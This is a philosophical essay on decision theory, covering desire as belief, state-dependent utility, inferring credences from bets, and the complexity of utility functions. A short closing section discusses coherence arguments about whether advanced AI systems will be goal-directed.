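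*Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) explains that requiring desire only to be close to belief, or proportional to it, doesn't help. A variation in *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) illustrates that the gap can be large. If the councillor had said that the two propositions were not both true, the resident's credence that the road was good would have been 1/3, but their credence that it was good given that the council was building it would have been 0.

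### Expected goodness

Broome (1991) replied in *Desire, belief and expectation* that a rational person should want something to the degree that she expects good from it, and that this is different from the probability that it is good. We sort the possible worlds by how good they are and average:

Des(A) = 1 × Prob(the world is good to degree 1, given A) + 2 × Prob(the world is good to degree 2, given A) + …

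with a term for every degree of goodness. If the road would lead to a world of goodness 10 with a probability of 0.6 and a world of goodness 2 with a probability of 0.4, its desirability is 6.8. This is just Jeffrey's formula with the worlds grouped by value, so it can't contradict Jeffrey's theory. Broome thought that followers and opponents of Hume could both accept it, and that they disagree about whether people's desires are what make a world good.

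Degrees of goodness also avoid a problem that doesn't involve learning. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine two friends, Ann and Bob, falling off a boat. We are, say, 95% sure that saving Ann would be good, and equally sure about Bob. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one. By the Desire-as-Belief thesis, our credence that saving both would be good should be 1.9, but no credence can be above 1. To keep the thesis, we could be at most 50% sure that saving Ann would be good. With six friends in the water, the limit for each would be one in six. Broome's formula can assign a value of 10 to one rescue and 20 to two.

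The drawback is that no single belief about the road now corresponds to the desire for it. In *Counterfactual desire as belief*, Williams (2010) grants that Broome's version is consistent, but notes that it is natural to also want an account of, for example, how believing that a gift to charity is good can motivate someone to give. Broome's formula uses beliefs about how good whole worlds are and how likely the gift makes each of them. It doesn't combine these into a belief that the gift is good, held with a strength that always equals the strength of the desire to give.

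### Whether learning A changes how desirable it is

Bradley and Stefánsson argue that the proof fails because Invariance is false in the theory that Lewis himself used. Jeffrey gave a tautology, such as "either I survive the day or I don't", a constant desirability, usually 0, because it is never news. The desirabilities of surviving and dying must therefore average to 0. If someone is 99% sure of surviving, and surviving has a desirability of 1, dying must have a desirability of −99:

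0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−99) = 0

Once she is certain that she will survive, the average consists of survival alone, so the desirability of survival must be 0. This makes sense if desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. It also fits what people would give up to make something true, since nobody should give up anything for what she knows she already has.

However, in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, Stefánsson reports that Jeffrey himself accepted a principle that implies Invariance, as did the decision theorist James Joyce. Williams also derives Invariance, by keeping the utility of each complete world fixed and letting only the credences change. Whether Invariance holds depends on whether we reset the zero point of the utility scale after each piece of news. When an agent learns that she will survive, the value of survival can stay the same on a fixed scale,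 but it falls to 0 on a scale that measures value relative to what she already knows.

The resetting scale blocks Lewis's proof, but it doesn't suit the original thesis. On that scale, anything the agent knows is exactly as desirable as a tautology. The thesis then implies that a patient who learned she was cured would be exactly as confident that being cured was good as she would have been that being poisoned was good, had she learned that instead. This is sensible if "good" means "good news from here on", but not if it means what people usually mean.

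Lewis had a separate argument for Invariance, that a complete description of a world includes what is good there, so a change in the agent's opinions about goodness shouldn't change how she values that world. He said he would have to value a world in which pain was the only good and everyone was about to suffer forever, though he gave that world almost no credence. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a description this complete would have to include a claim about its own goodness. They see no reason why someone who believes that rain tomorrow would be good must also accept propositions that evaluate themselves.

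Bradley and List keep both Invariance and the thesis by separating facts from values. Each of their possible worlds combines a factual state with an evaluative state, and the probability of the combination is the product of the two states' probabilities. Learning a fact then never changes a credence that is purely about values. The councillor's message mixes facts and values, so learning it breaks this independence. Williams also suspects that a rational agent may not be able to learn such a message by itself, without changing her mind about anything else. But a councillor could surely say it, and the resident could believe him.

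The separation works best for complete descriptions of the facts. Whether "the council builds the road" is good depends on traffic, noise and cost, so her credence that it is good can't be purely about values. Bradley and List think the thesis is most defensible when restricted to fully detailed factual states. A less detailed option would still get its desirability by averaging, which brings their version close to Broome's.

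When facts and values are correlated, Bradley and List would rather give up Invariance. In their example, an athlete who is poor at sprinting and good at the high jump hopes that the standards for a good decathlete favour jumping. If she learned that she would sprint well, she might hope for the opposite. Her view of which worlds are better would depend on what she expected to achieve.

### Whether "good" hides a condition

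Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, accepts Invariance but still thinks the proof is unsound. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially true that H would be good, so the thesis gives H a desirability of 1 and its negation a desirability of 0. Since these are the ends of the scale, every way for H to be true must be worth 1 and every way for it to be false must be worth 0. The desirability of A is then just the probability of H given A, and by the thesis

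Prob(A is good) = Prob(H given A)

Campbell concludes that credence in "A is good" is a conditional credence that already assumes A. Learning A can't change it, so the independence Lewis attacks always holds. On this view, the table about the road is incorrect because it lists "the road is good" and "the council builds it" as logically separate.

But the derivation seems to strengthen Lewis's case. If "the road is good" is an ordinary proposition with a fixed content, the resident can learn that either it is true or the council will build the road. Unless her credences are already extreme, learning this removes the independence Campbell needs. Lewis had shown in 1976 that, in general, no fixed proposition's probability can always equal a given conditional probability. Campbell accepts that Lewis could reply this way, although he thinks the 1976 result is mistaken.

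Someone could instead give up the ordinary proposition and say that desire equals a conditional credence. Campbell reports that Lewis called one version of this view "comparatively simple and unproblematic" and didn't try to refute it. In that version, there is a single objective good for everyone, and each agent wants A to the degree that she expects this good given A. A defender of this version would have to hold that all rational people ultimately want the same thing.

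Others had hoped to escape the proof with causal decision theory, which weighs outcomes by what an act would cause, not by what it is evidence for. Williams finds that most versions don't help. If an agent knows for certain how everything depends on her act, the causal formula gives the same weights as Jeffrey's, and a message like the councillor's causes the same trouble. If she knows the objective chances, a parallel proof works with chances in place of credences.

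The version that does escape reads "A is good" as "if A were true, things would be good" and takes the weights from the probabilities of such conditionals. Williams rejects it because following it can lead to terrible choices. Suppose you can have one sweet, or play a game in which you toss a coin a great many times. If every toss lands heads, you go to hell; otherwise, you get two sweets. On some theories of conditionals, it is simply true that if you played, the tosses wouldn't all land heads. Hell then gets no weight, so on this version you should play, even though you know there is a small chance of going there.

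### When "good" depends on the agent's state of mind

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but argue that it assumes "A is good" has the same content for every agent at all times. Lewis refutes the thesis that for each A there is one proposition whose probability equals the desirability of A in every rational state of mind. Hájek and Pettit propose instead that the proposition can differ from one state of mind to another. "Good" would then work like "here", which picks out a different place when the speaker moves. News could change what "A is good" means as well as how likely it is, so the proof would no longer show that an agent's desires must sometimes differ from her beliefs about what is good.

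Lewis had foreseen this move and thought it too easy. After the councillor's message, the road still has a desirability of 1/2, because the two cases in which the council builds it are still equally likely. The new content of "the road is good" can't be any combination of the three remaining cases, because no combination has a probability of 1/2. But we could use "this fair coin lands heads", which has the right probability although it has nothing to do with the road. If any proposition with the right probability will do, the revised thesis is almost trivial. Hájek and Pettit answer that the thesis would still be true, but they also look for theories of value on which the content would shift for a good reason.

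One such theory is subjectivism, as G. E. Moore described it. It holds that "the road is good" means "I approve of the road", so the sentence is about a different attitude when someone else says it, or when the same person says it later. Hájek and Pettit think expressivists, for whom calling something good expresses approval, may be committed to something similar.

This avoids the proof, but it doesn't by itself make belief match desire. Someone who knows her own mind may be certain that she approves of the road, even if she wants it only a little. Her credence in "I approve of the road" would then be 1, while the road's desirability might be 0.6. To get equality, the subjectivist must explain why her credence that she approves of the road should equal the road's desirability.

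Subjectivism also makes disagreement puzzling. If I say that the road is good and you say that it isn't, I report my approval and you report your disapproval, and both reports can be true. Lewis had made a similar objection to the idea that the content of "if" sentences varies with the speaker. Hájek and Pettit reply that people often assume they would have the same attitudes if they formed them properly. A difference in our attitudes then suggests that at least one of us has made a mistake, so we have something to discuss.

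They make a stronger case with the word "right". Many moral philosophers think that the right act is the one with the best expected results, given what the agent believes. Suppose someone is driving an injured friend to hospital. As far as she knows, the bridge is the fastest route, so it is right for her to take it. When she hears on the radio that the bridge is closed, it becomes right to take the tunnel. Her friend's survival can be objectively good throughout, but which act is right depends on what she believes.

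Disagreement is also easier to explain here. If the driver's passenger thinks the bridge is open, the two have different credences but the same values, so each has reason to ask what the other has heard.

The argument doesn't depend on judging acts by their results. Someone who thinks she must never harm anyone, whatever the consequences, still has to judge how likely each option is to cause harm. Someone who thinks she must keep her promises can only try to keep the ones she remembers. So what is right for them also depends on their credences.

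Hájek and Pettit compare "right" with "rational". Which option is rational, in the sense of maximising an agent's expected utility, plainly depends on her state of mind, so it should be no surprise if her desire to take an option goes with her belief that it is rational. They suggest that even Hume might not have objected, because he was probably concerned with beliefs about a world independent of our desires.

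In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), an earlier draft of their paper, Bradley and Stefánsson object that Hájek and Pettit's thesis still has only two levels of goodness. The case of Ann and Bob is still a problem, because a shift in what "good" means can't make us 190% sure of anything. Bradley and Stefánsson's own solution combines Broome's degrees of goodness with a rule for how the content shifts, on which "the world is good to degree 1" is true in exactly those worlds that currently have a desirability of 1.

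For example, suppose a candidate has an even chance of getting a job, and a world has a desirability of 1 if she gets it and −1 if she doesn't. Once she learns that she has the job, the zero point moves up to what was 1. The worlds where she has the job now belong to "good to degree 0" instead of "good to degree 1", and Broome's formula gives the job a desirability of 0, as it should on this scale. Her ranking of the worlds doesn't change. Unlike the coin, this rule doesn't let us pick a proposition just because its probability fits.

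Any utility function that refers to the agent's current mind requires the same care. Suppose part of someone's utility depends on whether "I get what I most want tonight" is true. In the morning she most wants to go to a concert. Then she hears that the singer is ill, and would rather stay at home. The news changes her credences, how desirable each possible evening is, and which of those evenings the phrase describes. If she kept the morning's content and only updated its probability, she would be calculating the probability of going to a concert she no longer wants to attend.

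Such a function can be coherent at each moment. But the same words may stand for different propositions on different days, so we can't compare their utilities over time as if they described one thing. We also need to know in advance how the content of those words depends on the agent's state of mind. Otherwise an observer can choose whatever content fits the agent's desires, and the claim that she wants what she believes to be good would be compatible with any desires, as it would be if we could redescribe outcomes without limit.

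### Wanting not to want

A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that she didn't want it. Jeffrey's theory can express both attitudes with a single utility function, because "I want to smoke" is a proposition that can be more or less desirable, like "I smoke". Suppose she sees three possibilities for this evening:

| This evening | Credence | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to smoke and does | 0.8 | 3 |
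| She wants to smoke but doesn't | 0.1 | 0 |
| She doesn't want to smoke and doesn't | 0.1 | 5 |

Smoking has a desirability of 3. Not smoking is equally likely to come with or without the wish to smoke, so its desirability is ½ × 0 + ½ × 5 = 2.5, and she would rather smoke. Wanting to smoke has a desirability of (0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 0)/0.9, or about 2.7, and not wanting to has a desirability of 5, so she would also rather not want to smoke. These preferences are consistent because they compare different propositions.

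Her wish also differs from a wish to be stopped from smoking. If someone hid her cigarettes while she still wanted one, she would get 0, the worst result in the table.

Jeffrey's formula can also favour an act that is only a sign of a welcome state of mind, as with arriving early for an interview. Suppose she rarely resists when she wants to smoke, so the credences in the table are 0.88, 0.02 and 0.1. The desirability of not smoking rises to (0.02 × 0 + 0.1 × 5)/0.12, or about 4.2, which is higher than that of smoking, even if not smoking does nothing to remove her desire to smoke.

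The formula has a different difficulty if she is holding a cigarette and wishes that she didn't want it now. If she is certain that she wants it, "I don't want it now" has a probability of 0. The formula gives no value to a proposition with a probability of 0, because it needs probabilities conditional on that proposition. The formula can represent her preference about what she will want tonight while she is unsure what that will be, but to represent a wish that her present wants were different, we need a way to value possibilities that she is certain are not actual.

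The theory allows more than one level of desires about desires. The smoker may wish that she cared less about wanting to smoke, and that wish concerns a further proposition. A problem arises when a world description must specify her attitude to every proposition, including the description itself. Bradley and Stefánsson found this problem in Lewis's defence of Invariance. The smoker's table avoids it because the table specifies only what she wants to do about a cigarette.

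## What choices reveal when tastes vary with the state of mind

The smoker's table listed her credences and utilities, but economists usually try to infer such figures from a person's bets. They can infer the wrong figures if the person's utility is state-dependent, as the football fan's was. A mood, for example, can change the value of everything the person might win.

Suppose a woman doesn't know whether tomorrow will be a calm day or an anxious one. She doesn't mind whether we promise her £10 if it is calm or £10 if it is anxious. Here are two accounts of her state of mind:

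| | Calm day | Anxious day |
|---|---|---|
| Credence (first account) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Value of a pound (first account) | 1 | 1 |
| Credence (second account) | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Value of a pound (second account) | 2 | 2/3 |

On the first account, each promise is worth ½ × 10 = 5. On the second, she expects to be anxious and would get less out of the money if she were, but each promise is still worth 5 (¼ × 20 for the calm day and ¾ × 6⅔ for the anxious one). The second account halves her credence in a calm day and doubles the value of everything she might receive on one. It also raises her credence in an anxious day by half and multiplies the values on such a day by ⅔. These changes cancel in every bet, however complicated, so we can't tell from her choices which account is right.

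The same adjustment works for any number of states. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, states it for an agent who gives every state some credence above zero. We can replace her credences with any others that are all above zero, as long as we also set

new utility in state s = old utility in state s × (old credence in s / new credence in s)

The product of credence and utility in each state is then the same as before, so the expected utility of every option is too. In Jeffrey's theory, the accounts that fit an agent's preferences lie along a line, but here there is no such limit. Savage's theorem yields a single probability function only because it is restricted to utility functions that are the same in every state. In the woman's case, it would yield the first account whether or not that account was true.

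### Aumann's letter to Savage

The classic statement of the problem is by the mathematician Aumann (1987), in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which the economist Jacques Drèze published in a collection of his own essays. Aumann's example was a man whose wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, makes the husband a surgeon, so that his wife has a reason to want his opinion, and has a decision theorist offer him bets on the result. A pound is worth 1 to him if she lives. Baccelli considers four ways in which her death might change him:

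- He becomes cautious, and the utility of money becomes its square root. He thinks success and failure equally likely. We offer him a choice between a bet on failure and a bet that pays only if the operation succeeds and a one in five draw also comes up. If the prize is £100, he prefers the second bet, which is worth 10 to him against 5. If it is £9, he prefers the first, which is worth 1.5 against 0.9. So his answer about which event is likelier changes with the prize.
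- He gives up worldly things, and each pound becomes a burden worth −1. He thinks there is a one in three chance that she will die. He would rather bet on something impossible than on her death, as if he thought the impossible event more likely.
- He is devastated, and no sum of money matters to him. He will pay nothing for a bet on her death, just like someone who is certain that she will live.
- He is downhearted, and a pound is worth half as much. He thinks success and failure equally likely, but he bets like someone who puts the chance of success at two thirds.

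The cautious man and the ascetic violate Savage's axioms, so an observer can at least see that something is wrong, but the other two satisfy every axiom, so their bets don't reveal the problem. Baccelli concludes that if an agent cares what she gets in some event, we can infer that she gives that event a credence above zero, but never that she thinks one event more likely than another.

Savage replied that the outcomes should mention the state, as in "£50, and my wife has died". As with regret, the theorem then requires the agent to have preferences about impossible acts, such as one that leads to "£50, and my wife has recovered" even if she dies. Baccelli adds that Savage's approach leaves no way to express state-dependent utility, although insurance economists routinely assume that the value of money depends on health. Savage admitted the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to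 live with it until something better comes along".

Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, reports that some theorists saw no need for anything better than state-independent utility. They regarded it as only a convenient way of writing the numbers down, since every account that fits an agent's choices predicts the same choices between bets. Tsakas replies that people often want to know someone's beliefs for reasons other than predicting that person's bets. An investor may ask what a property expert thinks about house prices to make her own decision, without caring whether the expert will buy a house. Similarly, a friend of the woman in our example may be deciding whether to keep tomorrow free in case she needs company. The friend has more reason to do so if the woman's credence in an anxious day is 3/4 than if it is 1/2.

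### Asking about imaginary lotteries

As Baccelli explains, an agent's ordinary choices give only the product of her credence and utility in each state. The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler therefore proposed also asking her to compare lotteries whose prizes combine a state with a sum of money. The observer states the chances in these lotteries, so the agent's answers depend only on her utilities. Dividing each product by the corresponding utility then gives her credence.

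For the woman, the best combination might be a calm day with £30, and the worst an anxious day with nothing. Give these utilities of 1 and 0. We can then place the others between them, as we placed Bangkok between Cardiff and Amsterdam. Suppose she finds a calm day with nothing exactly as good as a 40% chance of the best combination and a 60% chance of the worst. An anxious day with £30 is exactly as good as a 20% chance of the best and an 80% chance of the worst. So £30 adds 0.6 to a calm day but only 0.2 to an anxious one. Since she doesn't mind which day an actual £30 prize depends on,

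credence in calm × 0.6 = credence in anxious × 0.2

Her credences must be 1/4 and 3/4, and the second account is right.

This method works only if she values the combinations the same way when she imagines them as when she bets. We can check whether she ranks sums of money and lotteries over them in the same order in both settings. But if she exaggerates how much an anxious day would spoil the £30 when she only imagines it, her ranking may not reveal the exaggeration, and our estimate of her credence will be wrong.

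Some of the preferences she reports also couldn't be revealed by any choice. To choose a day when she is sure to be calm and gets £30 over a day when she is sure to be anxious and gets nothing, she would have to be certain she'll be calm while considering the first option and certain she'll be anxious while considering the second. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences like this if the agent can't influence the state, and that economists who want to identify beliefs must therefore stop relying on choices alone.

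Answers about moods may be easier to get than answers about a wife's death, because most people have had both calm and anxious days and can compare them. A drug that produced each mood with known probabilities would turn some of the hypothetical questions into real choices, although the woman might also dislike being drugged.

We can't learn the devastated husband's credence even from these answers. If he says that money would be worthless to him after his wife's death, we know that his refusal to bet on her death doesn't mean he thinks it impossible. But his utility for money would then be zero, and so would the product of that utility and his credence, so we can't calculate his credence by dividing the product by the utility.

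Drèze developed another approach for agents who can influence the state. In his example, an archer who has bet on missing the target may miss on purpose, so we can learn little about his skill from his bet. Drèze used choices like this, in which the agent can also change the odds, as evidence about beliefs and utilities together. People can often change the odds of their own moods. The method can't help with a mood the agent can't influence or one that has already occurred.

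### Betting on something related

Tsakas tries to keep to ordinary bets by asking about a second variable, which he calls a proxy. His example is a woman whose husband has a neurological disease and is paralysed. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays out $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money were worth the same to her whether or not he recovered, this would mean she was 90% sure he would.

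Suppose the husband unknowingly takes part in a trial that gives him an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo. His wife knows the odds but not which he received. We ask her to bet on which it was, with one set of bets that counts only if he recovers and another that counts only if he doesn't. Once she knows how his illness turned out, she no longer cares which he took, so money is worth the same to her whether it was the drug or the placebo, and her bets reveal her credences in the usual way.

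Suppose she is 80% sure that he took the drug if he recovers, and 40% sure if he doesn't. Overall she must be 50% sure, so if c is her credence in his recovery,

0.8c + 0.4(1 − c) = 0.5

and c is 0.25. That figure includes the help he may get from the drug. Her credence that he took the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Given that he took the placebo, then, her credence in his recovery is 0.05/0.5, or 10%. A placebo makes no difference to his chances, so this is also what she thought before the trial. Her insurance decision made her look 90% confident because a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

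The observer needs only two probabilities from her, but has to assume that she doesn't care which treatment her husband took once his condition is known, that she accepts the stated odds, and that her credence given the placebo equals her original one. Tsakas acknowledges that choices can't verify any of these assumptions, but thinks they are much easier to defend than the assumption that she values money equally whether or not her husband recovers. That seems right, but the first assumption is still about her utilities, so his method doesn't refute Baccelli's claim that choices alone are not enough.

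A proxy for a mood is harder to find. We could give the woman a capsule that has an even chance of containing caffeine, and have her place separate bets on its contents for a calm day and an anxious one. But to settle the bets, someone has to establish which mood she was in, and she may gain by misreporting it. She also knows that she has taken a capsule, and if worrying about it could make her anxious, her credence in being anxious given an empty capsule is no longer her original credence. In Tsakas's example, the husband doesn't know about the trial, which rules out this effect.

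Tsakas also suggests using a gene that half the population is known to carry. A gene linked to anxiety would avoid the worry about the capsule. However, a proxy needs at least as many possible values as there are states, so one gene, present or absent, can distinguish only two moods. If "anxious" covers everything from mild unease to panic, and carriers of the gene tend to panic, she may still care whether she has the gene after learning that she is anxious. The modeller would then need finer descriptions of her mood and a proxy with more values.

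### A summary of choices or a cause of them

These methods assume that the woman really has one pair of credences and not the other. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) describes an orthodox view, found in Savage and Jeffrey, on which preferences are basic and probabilities and utilities are mathematical constructions from them. On this view, the woman's two accounts summarize the same preferences. On the rival view, credences and utilities describe beliefs and desires that help to cause her choices, so at most one account is true.

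Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that we can't learn what is in an agent's mind from a representation theorem. It shows only that we can represent her as maximising expected utility, just as we could represent a cash machine as a bank clerk. Suppose that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, then swaps his credences and utilities for Moriarty's but keeps his old preferences. The theorem will still assign him the same functions, although they no longer match his credences and utilities.

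Meacham and Weisberg argue against the claim that the theorem's functions in fact describe people's beliefs and desires. They note that people often violate the axioms, as in the Allais choices, and that feelings can interfere with choice. For example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would leave the room rather than brush one off the desk. If we count every impulse that moves someone to act as part of her utility, then her utility is just whatever remains of her preferences after we take out her beliefs.

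A weaker claim is that the functions would describe anyone who satisfied the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg answer that we have no evidence about such people, and that they might have state-dependent utilities. The downhearted husband is an example, because he satisfies all of Savage's axioms and the theorem still assigns him the wrong credence.

The remaining option is to define "utility" as whatever number the theorem assigns. Then nobody who violates the axioms has utilities, and everyone who satisfies them maximises expected utility by definition, so advising anyone to maximise it is pointless. In one of Meacham and Weisberg's examples, Jones wants nothing more than to drink the glass of fine whisky in front of him, but he pours it down the sink. If his behaviour only has to fit some utility function, he has made no mistake, because it fits a puritan's.

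I find this convincing as an objection to inferring people's mental states from a theorem. It matters much less to an economist who only wants to predict how much insurance people will buy, since any function that fits their choices will do. But that economist can't then call one of the function's terms "anxiety" and say that it explains the purchase.

The philosopher Lyle Zynda proposed a compromise in which only the features shared by every representation are real. On his view, an agent does think one thing more likely than another, but there is no fact about how much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that we need such facts, for example to explain why people deliberate longer over some bets than others. State-dependent utility makes the compromise even less attractive. The woman's two accounts differ on whether an anxious day is more likely than a calm one, so if we allow both,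 the representations no longer share the comparison Zynda wanted to keep.

Meacham and Weisberg would rather treat credence and utility as everyday notions that psychology may refine. They would defend the rule of maximising expected utility as we defend an ethical claim, by considering its merits and our judgements about cases. Easwaran instead tries to derive the rule by starting with the agent's credences and the values of outcomes and asking which preferences these require. One of his principles is that an option is better than another if its outcome is better in every state. Another is that an option stays equally good if we make it worse by some amount in one state and better by the same amount in an equally probable state.

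Suppose calm and anxious days are equally likely, and an evening out is worth 10 on a calm day and 2 on an anxious one. An evening at home is worth 7 either way. Because the two kinds of day are equally likely, moving 4 units from the calm day to the anxious day gives an option that is as good as the evening out and worth 6 on both. Staying home is better than that option on either day, so the agent should stay home. Expected utility gives the same answer, 7 against 6, but the argument didn't assume that formula. Easwaran proves that, when probabilities and utilities are numerical, principles like these yield every preference between options with finite expected utilities, and that the principles never contradict each other.

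State-dependent utility causes no trouble for Easwaran's approach, because it doesn't infer utilities from choices. Easwaran requires outcomes to include everything the agent values, so "£30 on an anxious day" has its own value. He doesn't require the agent to have preferences about impossible acts, only that some preferences would be right for her if she considered them. But the comparison of the two evenings assumes that going from 10 to 6 on a calm day is as large a change as going from 2 to 6 on an anxious one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used preferences between lotteries to give such comparisons a meaning. Easwaran has to take these comparisons, which the woman's bets didn't reveal, as given.

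### A term that no choice reveals

Suppose the woman also likes calm days for their own sake, so a calm day adds 5 units to her utility however much money she has. Suppose too that she can't influence her mood. If she gives a calm day a probability of 1/2, this adds 2.5 units to the expected utility of every option. It never changes which option is best, so none of her choices could reveal this preference.

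If utility only summarises her choices, the functions with and without the extra 5 are equally correct, and it makes no sense to ask which one she really has. Meacham and Weisberg can say that she has this desire and that we may learn of it from other evidence, such as what she tells us or how she feels. On Easwaran's theory, the 5 units are part of the value of every outcome on a calm day. The theory correctly implies that they make no difference to what she should choose, but we can't use it to work out how large they are.

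The imaginary lotteries would reveal the term because they compare a calm day with an anxious one directly. Proxies would not, because the formula in Tsakas's 2023 paper leaves a constant free in each state. We can add any amount to the value of the husband's recovery without changing the wife's credences or choices, so we can't use his method to determine whether she prefers him to recover, although Tsakas wrote in 2022 that it gives that statement a formal meaning. We learn that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, but someone can also value money more in a situation she dreads, as people do when they are ill and need expensive treatment.

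The woman's liking for calm would affect her choices if she found a way to influence her mood. If a walk raised the chance of a calm day from 50% to 70%, the extra 5 units from calm would justify an effort of up to 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit, besides any effect on the value of her money. It would be odd to say that she acquired the desire for calm when she discovered the walk. A defender of the summary view can avoid saying so by counting what she would have chosen if walks had been an option, but then the summary covers hypothetical choices as well as those she can make.

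## How complex a utility function can be

If someone's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, some utility function represents them. But a function that predicts everything she would choose, in real and hypothetical cases, may be too long to write down. She may not know it, and there may be no procedure for working it out.

Suppose an evening can have or lack each of 20 features, such as music, company, hunger and anxiety, and the features can interact in any way. The utility function then needs a value for each of 1,048,576 possible evenings. We could measure these values by asking the agent to choose between lotteries, but at one evening a minute, day and night, this would take her about two years.

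The theorem shows that one number for each evening is enough to rank all of the infinitely many lotteries over the evenings. To use fewer numbers than evenings, we need a further assumption about how the features combine.

The simplest assumption is that each feature adds a fixed amount, so that 20 weights are enough. We can test this by offering a choice between two coin tosses:

- Heads brings a calm evening with friends, and tails an anxious evening alone.
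- Heads brings a calm evening alone, and tails an anxious evening with friends.

Both tosses give an even chance of calm and an even chance of company, so an additive function must value them equally, whatever its weights. Suppose company is worth 5 to someone when she is calm but −1 when she is anxious, and a calm evening alone is worth 3 more than an anxious one. Then the first toss is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 0 = 4 to her, and the second is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1.

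States of mind often break additivity because they change the value of so many other things. Anxiety, for example, can spoil a meal, a concert or a conversation. Even so, the function can need far fewer than a million values. Suppose 5 of the 20 features are states of mind, which can interact with one another in any way and change the weights of the other 15 features, whose contributions are added together. Each of the 32 combinations of states of mind then needs a starting value and 15 weights, which makes 512 numbers in total. If any two of the 20 features can interact but no three can, 210 numbers are enough. The length of the description depends much more on how many features interact at once than on how many features there are.

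### A function that fits any behaviour

We can also write a utility function for an agent without knowing what it wants. In every situation, we give a utility of 1 to the action the agent takes and 0 to every other action. The agent then maximises utility whatever it does.

This can fail if utilities add up over time. Suppose a machine runs for two steps and switches itself off at the third. It gets 1 for each step, or 3 in total. If it had stayed on at the third step, it would have lost 1 but could have earned 1 at every later step, so switching off doesn't maximise its total. We can fix this by giving the machine 0 at every step once it departs from what it actually does, or by giving 1 to its complete actual history and 0 to every other history.

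AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, concludes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that no history of behaviour can prove an agent incoherent, because the agent may value exactly that history above all others. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this point against the argument that advanced AI systems will pursue goals, and may therefore be dangerous, simply because they will have coherent preferences. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches. The creature is coherent if it values its own series of twitches most, but it has no goal in the usual sense.

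A money pump doesn't settle the matter, for the same reason as with the diner and his pizzas. AI Impacts suggests that the twitching creature may care about "whole delicate histories and relationships". Broome's rule about which differences may count could exclude the creature's utility function, but only if we judge that no series of twitches is better than another.

Competition and training may still favour agents that we can usefully describe as maximising something. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that competition may eliminate agents that pay to trade in circles, and that developers train AI agents by scoring what they do. This argument seems right, but it depends on facts about competition and training that don't follow from the theorem alone.

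We could instead allow only the final state of the world to count as an outcome. An agent could then no longer justify paying to go in a circle. But this would also rule out preferences about keeping promises or winning a prize fairly, because these depend on what happened earlier.

### What a useful description has to do

An agent that thinks about its own thinking is harder to describe. Someone choosing between two flats may look for more information, try another way of comparing them, or wonder whether she should move at all. Expected utility theory covers part of this. Suppose the first flat is worth 6 to her, and the second is equally likely to be worth 2 or 9, an average of 5.5. If she had to choose now, she would take the first. If an hour's research told her what the second is worth, she would take it if it is worth 9 and the first flat otherwise, for an average of 7.5. The research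 is therefore worth up to 1.5 to her.

But this calculation also takes effort, so she has to decide whether it is worth doing, and that decision takes effort too. The theory also starts from a list of options, so it doesn't explain how she thinks of a third flat or realises she has been asking the wrong question.

The function that gives 1 to whatever she does avoids these problems, because it covers everything she does, including hesitation and new ideas. Its defenders can add that it need not be very long, since we can build it by taking the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour and adding an instruction to give 1 to whatever the program outputs. But the program already reproduces her behaviour without that instruction. Adding it is like converting a file to a new format that takes up slightly more space and has no other advantage.

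A utility function should therefore be shorter than a list of the behaviour it describes, and it should predict choices that aren't on the list. Suppose we watch someone make 1,000 choices between pairs of evenings. We can record them in 1,000 binary digits, one for each choice. Suppose that 20 weights, each written with 10 digits, give the right answer 95% of the time. We need 200 digits for the weights and about 286 to specify which 50 choices they get wrong. The table compares this with other descriptions, and also shows what happens after 10,000 choices:

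| Description | Digits for 1,000 choices | Digits for 10,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| List of the choices | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 20 weights, right 95% of the time | 486 | 3,064 |
| Weights and interactions between pairs, right 99% of the time | 2,181 | 2,908 |
| A separate value for every evening, always right | 10,485,760 | 10,485,760 |

With 1,000 choices, we do better to ignore the way anxiety spoils company and treat the choices that don't fit as exceptions. With 10,000, including the interactions saves more digits than it adds. The same would be true of the separate values only if we had watched someone's choices for many lifetimes.

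These figures depend on our list of features. If we counted "is the evening she will choose" as a feature, a single weight would fit every choice she makes, so we have to settle the list before we look at her choices.

A short utility function that predicts well can still be useless if the agent follows a simple rule. A thermostat turns on the heating whenever the room is below 19 degrees. A function that assigns 1 to following this rule is short and predicts correctly, but it only repeats the rule. A utility function for temperature would tell us more if it were accurate. Levine suggests checking this by connecting the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. An agent that wanted a warm room and knew about the new wiring would leave the air conditioner off. So attributing a utility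 function for warmth to an agent is useful only if the agent acts differently when its actions have different effects.

### Worlds that no program can evaluate

A utility function with a short description may still be impossible to compute, like the one that gives 1 to every program that eventually stops and 0 to every other program. Demski (2020) argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that such functions seem to be a problem mainly because of a mistaken view of utility. On the view he rejects, an agent's beliefs are about which complete physical world is actual. Its utility function gives each world a number that a program could calculate, to any desired accuracy, from a full description of that world.

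This view makes states of mind awkward to value. If a world is only an arrangement of particles and the agent cares about being conscious or calm, its utility function must include a way to identify conscious or calm minds from that arrangement before it can assign a value.

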